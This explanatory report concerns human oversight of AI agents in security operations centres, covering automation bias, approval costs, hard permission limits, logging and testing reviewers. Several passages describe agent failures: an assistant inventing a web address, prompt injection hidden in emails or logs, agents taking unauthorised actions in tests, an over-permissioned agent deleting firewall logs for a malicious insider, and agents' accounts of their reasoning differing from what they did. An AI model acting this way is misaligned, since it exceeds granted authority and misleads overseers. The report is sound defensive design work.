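The analysts often overruled the AI when it raised an alarm or gave an uncertain verdict, but they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. Microsoft's trial found a similar pattern. The analysts on this network may have been entirely justified, because most alerts are harmless and they had information that the AI lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as harmless involved a service that can hide traffic from outsiders but that students on the network commonly use.

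Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern about overtrust, because analysts changed verdicts and caught some of the AI's mistakes. One analyst asked where a web address had come from and discovered that the AI had invented it. These corrections show that the analysts were reading the drafts, but not how many mistakes they overlooked. The researchers didn't plant errors or have anyone independently reinvestigate the tickets, so nobody knows whether any of the 38 "harmless" verdicts was a missed attack.

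The setting may also have encouraged caution. Analysts used the assistant voluntarily and at their own risk, and the SOC's managers allowed only more experienced analysts to use it. The researchers wonder whether trust would change if management officially approved the tool.

### Experts, and the cost of too little trust

Many studies that found strong automation bias didn't involve experts doing their own jobs. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine that did paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did show bias on their own tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

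Experience within a profession may also matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites earlier evidence that less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when software disagreed with them. It describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, since some studies found that people relied on automation more under pressure and others found that they relied on it less.

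Expertise does not fully protect people from overtrust. Microsoft's participants were professional analysts doing a task from their own field, and wrong "harmless" verdicts still had a large effect on them. However, they had no stake in the company that received the emails, and might have looked harder at threats to their own employer.

People can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

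It is hard to say how common such undertrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably far too high. The total number of rounds suggests that the calculation included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, it counted participants who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice.

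In Microsoft's trial, analysts with AI missed about as many attacks by ignoring the agent's correct verdicts as by following its wrong ones. Each had four malicious emails that the agent had labelled correctly. They dismissed 12% of these, or about 0.48 emails each. Accepting the planted "harmless" verdict led them to miss another 0.46 each.

Overall, analysts missed about 19% of malicious emails with AI and 18% without it. Seeing the agent's verdict on every email had little effect on how many attacks they missed, but it changed which ones. The benefit was that analysts raised fewer than half as many false alarms with AI.

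One agent can encourage both overtrust and undertrust. In the worked example, nearly all the alerts the agent closes are harmless, so analysts learn to leave them closed. But more than 95% of the alerts it escalates are harmless too, so analysts may also learn to dismiss its warnings.

### Remedies for the individual

Explanations can make a bad verdict more convincing, even though they are meant to help the analyst recognise it. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested people who supervised drones that explained their actions. Participants understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when the drones had acted correctly, but only 23% when the drones had made a wrong decision. Five experts accepted a drone's false report of a person in the scene. The researchers concluded that the explanations had made automation bias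 worse. In Microsoft's trial, the planted errors also came with plausible explanations.

Evidence that an analyst can check at a glance seems more useful than a written argument. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts hardly used their assistant while it presented its findings as text, but became much more willing to use it after the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Its share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, though other changes contributed too.

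Separate software takes these screenshots, so the text-only model can't invent them. That makes made-up facts easier to catch, but a genuine screenshot of an empty search doesn't show that the agent searched in the right place. Greater use also doesn't necessarily mean better checking, and the university study didn't measure whether screenshots helped analysts catch more errors.

Asking analysts to decide before they see the AI's verdict prevents them from simply copying it. Everyone in the aircraft experiment decided first, and members of the public still switched to the AI's wrong answer about 18% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show whether the order helped. Deciding first also loses much of the time the AI would save, since the analyst has to investigate each alert anyway, so it is more practical for a sample of alerts than for all of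 them.

Another idea is to show analysts the evidence for and against each verdict, but none of the three security studies tested this. The closest result is from the triage system AIDA, where adding AI agents to challenge and judge each verdict reduced false alarms but caught no more attacks. People might make better use of the objections than the AI agents did, but only if the system has found the relevant evidence.

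A system can also withhold its verdict when it is unsure, leaving people to judge those cases themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding verdicts reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In a SOC, fewer errors overall would not make up for more missed attacks. An agent that withholds its verdict should at least give the reason, such as a missing log.

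Rewards and early exposure to errors had little effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, although the bonus was only £0.75. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no better at catching later errors than those whose first three were all right. A short demonstration of the agent's mistakes during training may therefore not be enough to keep analysts alert.

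Making disagreement easy may help more. When participants didn't have to supply the right figure, they rejected more wrong suggestions but also more correct ones. This trade-off is often worthwhile for alerts that an agent has closed, because an analyst who reopens a harmless alert loses only a few minutes. Reopening an alert should therefore take no more clicks or paperwork than leaving it closed.

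### Loss of skill

Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they don't use. An operator who takes over from a failed system needs more skill than usual, because the situation is probably abnormal, but has had less practice than before the work was automated.

One of the clearest measurements comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies (bowel examinations). It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the introduction. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The decline appeared within months, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of it.

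None of the three security studies measured how well analysts worked after losing access to the AI, but one result from Microsoft's trial hints that practice matters. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their time on reported phishing emails. If he is right, senior analysts have already lost some of their ability by leaving the task to juniors, and the same could happen to juniors if an agent takes it over.

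This could happen in the university SOC, where most analysts are students and the job is part of their training. Those who used the assistant had worked there for at least six months, so they had learned to investigate alerts by hand. By the end of the study, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A new student who started with the assistant might never learn which logs to search, and would then struggle to notice when the assistant had searched the wrong ones.

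The effect on skill probably also depends on which alerts the AI handles. If it removes only harmless alerts, real attacks make up a larger share of what analysts see, which might sharpen their judgement, as it seemed to in Dutt and colleagues' training experiment. If it also handles the obvious attacks, analysts get the ambiguous ones and have little practice on the clear cases from which they can learn what an attack looks like.

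## How to design oversight that catches mistakes

Even experienced supervisors will miss some of an agent's mistakes, and they may miss more as the agent improves, so asking them to stay alert is not enough. An organisation also has to decide for which actions it can tolerate mistakes, and use software to block all others until a person approves them. The actions that need approval have to be few enough for someone to examine each one properly.

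The most detailed official advice on designing such oversight is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which comes from six national cyber agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The advice covers all kinds of AI agents, not just those that defend networks. It consists mostly of recommendations and invented scenarios, so it is better evidence of what officials expect than of what works.

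### List the actions, then sort them

The first step is to list every action the system can take. The list should be based on the system's permissions, because a vendor's description usually covers only what the vendor intends the system to do. Microsoft says that an administrator setting up an agent in Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, can give the agent its own identity or let it inherit the administrator's credentials. An agent that inherits a senior administrator's credentials may be able to read the finance director's files, even if it only needs to read security logs.

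The list should include actions that don't look like security measures, such as emailing an employee or running up charges for cloud services. It should also include requests to other agents. The agencies describe a "confused deputy" problem, in which somebody with few rights gets a trusted system to do what they couldn't do themselves. For example, a triage agent with read-only access to logs can in effect isolate machines if it can tell a containment agent to do so.

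The second step is to sort the actions by reach (how many people and systems a mistake would affect) and reversibility (how quickly and completely somebody could undo it). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar criteria, plus the likelihood of harm, which a firm has to estimate through testing. At this stage, the firm can often replace an action with a safer one. For example, quarantining a suspicious email protects the recipient just as well as deleting it, and staff can restore the email later.

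When sorting the agent's actions by how easily they can be reversed, the team should also ask how it would find out about a mistake. Closing an alert, for example, looks like the most reversible action on the list because reopening it takes one click, but nobody will reopen it without knowing that the agent was wrong.

### What approving every step would cost

The most cautious policy is to put every action at level 2, where the system proposes and a person approves. If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and each takes five minutes to check, the checking takes almost 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for two or three analysts. If 1% of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they still approve an average of 0.8 wrong actions a day, or about 290 a year.

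The 60% is an assumption and may be too high. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts spotted fewer than half of the AI's wrong "malicious" verdicts, though those emails were hard to judge even without AI.

Under these assumptions, the firm spends about 14 hours of checking on each mistake it catches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm the mistake would have done. Let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, H the harm from one wrong action and k the cost of checking one proposal. Approval pays for itself when:

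w × c × H > k

If an analyst costs £40 an hour, a five-minute check costs £3.33, and H has to be more than about £560 for the check to save money. In the invented figures used earlier for containment, wrongly isolating the accountant's laptop cost £200, so checking such proposals costs more than it saves. Wrongly shutting down the central login server cost £500,000, so checking a proposal to do that saves £3,000 on average. The formula leaves out the harm an attacker can do while correct proposals wait for approval, so approval costs more than these figures suggest, especially at night.

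People who oppose human approval of every step complain mainly about delay. Sasha Slankamenac, the software architect who told IT-Online that a business might accept a small share of wrong actions, points out that a firm can automate a whole investigation and still have the response waiting for one person. He would rather people used their judgement to set policy and make important decisions. Scale is another objection. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that enterprises will deploy thousands of agents, and a company with that many would receive far more than 200 proposals a day.

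Some mistakes can't be undone. The six agencies recommend that agents never carry out high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without a person's prior approval. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, because an attacker who had taken control of an agent could use it to hide evidence of the attack. Reviewers who miss 40% of wrong proposals still stop the other 60%, and they may know things the agent doesn't, such as that the payroll runs that night.

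In one passage the agencies go much further and say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most of what a SOC might ask an agent to do, including reading an accountant's mailbox. But elsewhere in the guidance they explain how to control high-stakes actions by requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve, so they seem to expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. They also don't weigh the risk of a wrong action against the risk of letting an attack continue, which is the central difficulty in defence.

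Slankamenac, for his part, also wants approval for some actions and a ban on others. Suppose 20 of the 200 daily proposals concern servers or administrators' accounts, and the other 180 concern laptops and ordinary accounts. The firm could approve only the 20 and spend three times as long on each:

| | Approve all 200 | Approve only the 20 serious ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time per proposal | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
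| Total time per day | 16 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 60% | 90% |
| Serious mistakes that pass | One every 12 or 13 days | One every 50 days |
| Minor mistakes that pass | 0.7 a day | 1.8 a day |

The second policy lets through more than twice as many minor mistakes, each of which takes up an hour or two of somebody's time, but it saves analysts nearly 12 hours a day and lets through only a quarter as many serious mistakes. The 90% catch rate is a guess, because nobody has measured how much extra time helps reviewers catch mistakes. If the rate stayed at 60%, as many serious mistakes would get through as before, but the firm would still save the 12 hours. Requiring approval for every step is therefore a poor policy for an agent that makes this many proposals, but there is a strong case for requiring it for the serious ones.

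The agent shouldn't decide which proposals are serious. The agencies leave that decision to the system's designers or operators, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. The approval requirement should depend on a fact the agent can't change, such as whether the account belongs to the administrators' group.

### Set a level for each action

Here are five actions for the accountant's firm, with the autonomy levels from the scale at the start (2 means approval before action, 3 means action within set limits, and 4 means that a person only audits):

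| Action | Effect of a mistake | How the firm finds out and undoes it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Wasted effort, or private data in the wrong place | An audit of searches; nobody can make the agent's report unread | 4 |
| Close an alert | An attack continues | An audit or later damage; an analyst reopens it | 3 |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | One person can't work | The user calls; an analyst releases it | 3 |
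| Suspend an ordinary account | One person is locked out of everything | The user calls; the help desk restores it | 3 |
| Disable an administrator's account | Repairs stop, perhaps across the company | Colleagues notice; another administrator restores it | 2 |

Level 2 isn't practical for closing alerts. The agent in the earlier worked example closes 9,791 alerts a day, and spending five minutes approving each closure would take 816 hours. The firm instead has to restrict which alerts the agent may close and test the closures afterwards.

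The last row is debatable, because an attacker who controls an administrator's account can do more damage than one who controls a laptop, which makes waiting more harmful. The firm could allow a milder step at level 3, such as ending the administrator's sessions and blocking new ones from unfamiliar devices, while a person decides whether to disable the account. As with the threshold for containment, the right choice depends on the measured error rate and the harm that acting wrongly or waiting would cause.

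Even isolating a machine that controls physical equipment may be dangerous, since it could cut operators off from a pump they need to stop. The agencies refer operators of these systems to separate guidance by CISA, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. A firm should give these machines their own rows in the table and have the engineers who run the equipment set the level.

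### Enforce the levels outside the model

A firm can write "never disable an administrator's account without approval" in the agent's prompt, its written instructions. The agent will probably comply, but the prompt cannot block the action. The model weighs the instruction along with everything else it reads, and may misinterpret it or give it too little weight in a long investigation. It may also follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or a log entry, a technique called prompt injection. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in tests.

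A hard limit works regardless of what text the model produces, because other software checks each request and refuses the forbidden ones. Slankamenac advises that an agent that must never delete infrastructure should run under an identity without the right to delete it. In the agencies' example of an agent without such a limit, a company gives the agent broad write access so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no right to delete the logs himself.

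In practice, hard limits take several forms:

- **A separate account for each agent**, with only the rights its task requires. An agent that investigates alerts needs to read the logs but should never be able to change them, or it could destroy the evidence of its own mistakes.
- **Rights that last for one action.** Once a person has approved the proposal, the system issues a credential that can disable that one administrator's account and expires a few minutes later.
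- **A check at the moment of action.** The agencies warn about agents whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. If the accountant became an administrator at noon, such an agent might still treat her account as ordinary in the afternoon.
- **A list of things the agent may never touch**, such as the tools for releasing isolated machines, and a cap on how many actions it may take in an hour.
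- **A ban on changing its own rights** or passing them to another agent.

Permissions alone are too coarse to control which alerts an agent closes, because a system that lets it close one alert will usually let it close any. The firm needs a rule between the agent and the alert queue that rejects some closures. The rule should use facts the model doesn't produce, such as the alert's risk score or a record that a search failed. Canale tested a rule of this kind in a simulation, which missed four more attacks when he removed it.

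The agencies also suggest that a second agent check each task against policy before the first carries it out. This may catch some errors, but it isn't a hard limit because an attacker's text could mislead both models.

A team should try to break the limits it sets on an agent. In a test system, someone can tell the agent to disable an administrator's account without approval and confirm that the request fails. The team should repeat the test after every product update and set an alert for any change that widens the agent's rights. Reading the descriptions of settings isn't enough, because one of Microsoft's "semi" automation levels is described as requiring approval, but the attack disruption feature acts without waiting for it.

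### Name the approver, the deputy and the person who can undo it

Each action at level 2 needs a named approver and a deputy for when the approver is asleep or on holiday. The approver should be someone who knows what the action would interrupt. For the payroll server, that may be the payroll manager as well as an analyst. The request should show the exact action, the evidence for it and any searches that failed, so that the approver isn't judging from a summary alone.

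Every change the agent makes, with or without approval, also needs a person who can reverse it. That person must have the necessary access rights at the time, and a small firm may have nobody with those rights available at night. The agent might also lock out the administrator who is supposed to undo its mistakes. An emergency account that the agent cannot disable solves this problem, provided somebody has tested it recently.

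The firm must also decide what happens if nobody answers. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person whenever they are uncertain. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but if a defensive agent stops, the attacker can keep working. After ten minutes without an answer, the system might do better to take the milder step of ending the administrator's sessions while it keeps calling the deputy. This fallback can also be wrong, so it needs its own row in the table.

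Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the whole system. The EU's AI Act requires this for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, the people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state". For a containment agent, it isn't obvious which state is safe. If the agent has isolated 30 laptops when somebody stops it, releasing them all may let an attacker back into the network, but leaving them isolated may keep 29 innocent people from working. The firm should decide in advance what will happen, and may well choose to keep the laptops isolated until an analyst has looked at each one.

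### Log every decision

When something goes wrong, the team needs to be able to reconstruct what the agent knew and did. A useful record of one decision contains:

- the alert, and every search with its outcome (records found, nothing found or search failed)
- the verdict, the action and the rule that permitted it
- the version of the model and its instructions
- who approved the action, when the request appeared and when the answer came
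- whether anybody later reversed the action, and why

The record should come from the tools that carried out the searches and actions. An agent's written account of its reasoning is useful for finding leads, but it may differ from what the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing agents' reports with independent system logs and flagging discrepancies. They also warn that complete records of an agent's reasoning can be enormous and repetitive, which makes them hard to search. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short structured record of every decision, and to keep the full text of the reasoning only for a limited time.

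Giving each agent its own identity also helps. If an agent acts with an analyst's credentials, the log will show that the analyst isolated a server, and nobody will be able to count the agent's mistakes.

### Set conditions for changing the level, and a date on which it lapses

Security leaders have clear ideas about what an agent should have to show before it gets more freedom. In Strike48's survey, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, the five most common requirements were:

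| Requirement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A record of accurate results on the organisation's own systems | 57% |
| Complete logs of what the agent did and which data it used | 53% |
| Limits that software enforces, as well as instructions to the agent | 46% |
| A clear definition of each agent's scope | 44% |
| A dependable way to reverse whatever the agent does | 40% |

These demands are sensible, but Strike48 sells agents, and what respondents say they want may differ from what they insist on when buying. Fewer than half chose technical enforcement, which is surprising because without it nothing forces the agent to stay within its defined scope. The ability to undo actions offers only limited reassurance, since it doesn't help when the agent has wrongly dismissed an attack. None of the five requirements covers what would make a leader withdraw an agent's autonomy.

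The agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages, evaluating it continuously and reducing its access after failures. In some cases, software can restrict the agent automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A firm should write down the conditions for these changes before the agent starts work, because they are hard to agree on after an incident, when some colleagues want to ban the system and others depend on it.

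A rule for lowering an agent's level of autonomy should allow for mistakes that occur by chance. If the firm accepts that 2% of laptop isolations will be wrong, and the agent isolates 50 laptops a month, the agent will make one mistake a month on average. Lowering the level after two mistakes in a month would then penalise an agent that performed as agreed in about one month in four. A threshold of four mistakes would do so in about one month in 56. If the agent's error rate rose to 10%, the firm would detect the change with that threshold within the first month about 75% of the time. A single mistake that does serious harm should be enough to lower the level.

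Here are the rest of the entries for the same five actions. The numbers are illustrative:

| Action | Hard limit | People | Lower the level if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Read-only; no medical or personnel records | SOC manager can withdraw access | The agent searches records unrelated to its cases |
| Close an alert | Tested alert types only; low risk score; no failed search | Shift lead reopens | It closes a planted attack of a type it used to catch |
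| Isolate an employee's laptop | No servers; at most 10 an hour | Analyst on duty releases | Four are wrong in a month |
| Suspend an ordinary account | No administrators; at most 10 an hour | Help desk restores | Four are wrong in a month |
| Disable an administrator's account | One-use right, issued after approval | Head of IT approves; SOC manager deputises; a second administrator restores | One proposal misstates the evidence |

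Each level should also have an end date, perhaps six months away. On that date, any action above level 2 drops back to level 2 unless the responsible manager renews the higher level based on new test results. A change of model should end the higher level early. Without an end date, a permission granted after a successful trial can stay in force after the model, staff and network in the trial have changed.

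The fallback has to be workable. If laptop isolation drops to level 2, somebody must be on duty to approve the proposals, so the date shouldn't fall on a public holiday. Closing alerts needs a different fallback, because nobody can approve thousands of closures a day. The firm could return the affected alert types to whatever queue and fixed rules it used before the agent.

### Keep checking the agent and its reviewers

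The tests that justified an agent's level of autonomy have to continue after it starts work. Each week, analysts can recheck a random sample of the alerts it closed, plus some from groups where mistakes seem likely, such as new alert types. A sample with no errors is weak evidence that the agent missed no attacks, so the team also has to keep planting test attacks. It should keep changing them so that nobody tunes the system to an old set.

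The same method can test the reviewers. The team can occasionally slip a wrong proposal into the approval queue, such as one to disable an administrator's account because of a login that plainly came from the office. The team must disconnect the proposal from the real system so that approving it does nothing. This lets the team measure the catch rate instead of assuming it is 60%. If reviewers reject 12 of 20 planted proposals, the measured rate is 60%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 78%. Reviewers should know that the team does this but not when. Managers should use the results to judge the process, because analysts who are punished for approving planted errors may start rejecting good proposals to be safe.

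People also need to practise without the AI. For half a day each month, analysts could handle a batch of alerts by hand while the agent's verdicts stay hidden. This keeps up their skills and prepares them for an outage at the AI provider. Comparing their verdicts with the agent's afterwards also gives the firm an independent check on the agent. The team should rehearse the other arrangements too, by calling the deputy at three in the morning and by releasing an isolated laptop that no longer responds to the security service.

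### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Analysts can keep approving proposals long after they have stopped reading them. This is usually visible in the approval log. If checking a proposal takes five minutes and an analyst approved 200 in 40 minutes, each got an average of 12 seconds. A few quick approvals mean little, because some proposals are obvious. It is a stronger sign if analysts spend no more time on hard cases than on easy ones, or approve proposals in bursts at the end of a shift. Setting a minimum review time won't help much, because a busy analyst can leave the window open and do something else.

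Another sign is that nobody has overruled the system for months. In three months, the agent in the approval example would make about 180 wrong proposals, and reviewers who caught 60% of them would reject about 108. If they rejected none, either the agent has become far better than the tests suggested or nobody is checking, and planted errors will show which. A lack of rejections is much weaker evidence when the agent makes few proposals. At the same error rate, an agent that made five a week would have about a 68% chance of going three months without reviewers catching a mistake, even if they read every proposal.

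Other signs don't appear in the log. The named approver may have left the company, or the analysts on duty may not know how to stop the agent. Levels may have expired without anybody noticing. People may have to justify rejections to their manager but never approvals, which makes approving easier.

Reminding reviewers to take more care is unlikely to be enough. The firm can reduce the number of proposals until each gets proper attention, or it can accept that the action runs without effective approval, move it to level 3 and add the hard limits and audits that level requires. Moving the action to level 3 is safer than keeping an approval step that nobody performs, because managers who believe a person is checking have less reason to add other protection.

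### Whether EU law requires this of security tools

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. The provider of a high-risk system must supply it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it or decide not to use it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy, and the provider can build them into the product or specify them for the customer to carry out. Awareness is a modest requirement, though, since analysts in Microsoft's trial knew the agent made mistakes and still accepted many of them.

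Most AI systems that only defend networks probably fall outside Article 14. The most relevant high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude them. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the category applies only if authorities have formally designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity.

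The exemption is less clear for agents that act. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an exempt tool that monitors an energy grid's networks, alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that can isolate those control systems does more, though it may still count as solely for cybersecurity. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that even the narrower definition of a safety component adopted in July includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. A product that also detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability would probably be high-risk, because the Commission lists that use as an example of high-risk AI.

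The guidelines won't settle such cases for good. They aren't binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of 2026.

According to Orrick, the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the December 2027 date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An organisation outside the Act's scope can still use Article 14 as a checklist when it buys a system, particularly the requirements that people be able to overrule and stop the system.

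The US standards institute, NIST, is writing a Cyber AI Profile to help organisations manage the risks of AI in cybersecurity. One of its three focus areas is the use of AI for defence. The profile is guidance, not law, and NIST still listed it as a draft in August 2026, on its page for the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026). According to NIST, participants at a later workshop on the draft discussed specific, risk-based guidance and worked use cases. This suggests that the draft was still too general for a SOC to work out from it which actions need approval.

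### Who answers for an outsourced system's error

Suppose the accountant's firm uses a managed security service, and the service's agent wrongly closes the alert about the login from Brazil. The service provider, the maker of the product and the developer of the model may all have contributed to the mistake. The firm will usually still have to answer to its customers and regulators, because hiring a provider doesn't normally transfer the firm's legal duties. Whether the firm can recover its losses depends on the contract and the local law.

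Vendors tend to leave responsibility with the customer. Microsoft's documentation for Security Copilot states that customers "remain responsible for reviewing outputs, validating decisions" and complying with the law. It also warns that overreliance could result in missed threats. This division of responsibility is fair when an analyst reads an assistant's answers one at a time, but it is harder to apply to a service that closes thousands of alerts, since no customer could review them all.

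A customer that relies on such a service should therefore settle these points in the contract:

- which actions the AI may take without approval, and at what level
- how many of the customer's alerts it closes, and how many of those the provider rechecks
- notice before the model or the agent's rights change
- access to the decision log, and permission to plant attacks without warning
- who reverses a wrong action, and how quickly
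- how soon the provider must report that it has wrongly closed an alert, and what it pays if that causes a loss

A named senior person in the firm should be accountable for each decision to let AI act alone, even when a provider operates the system. The agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. Without a named person, blame tends to fall on the last analyst to approve the action. If that analyst had 12 seconds to review each proposal, the manager who set up the queue is mainly responsible.
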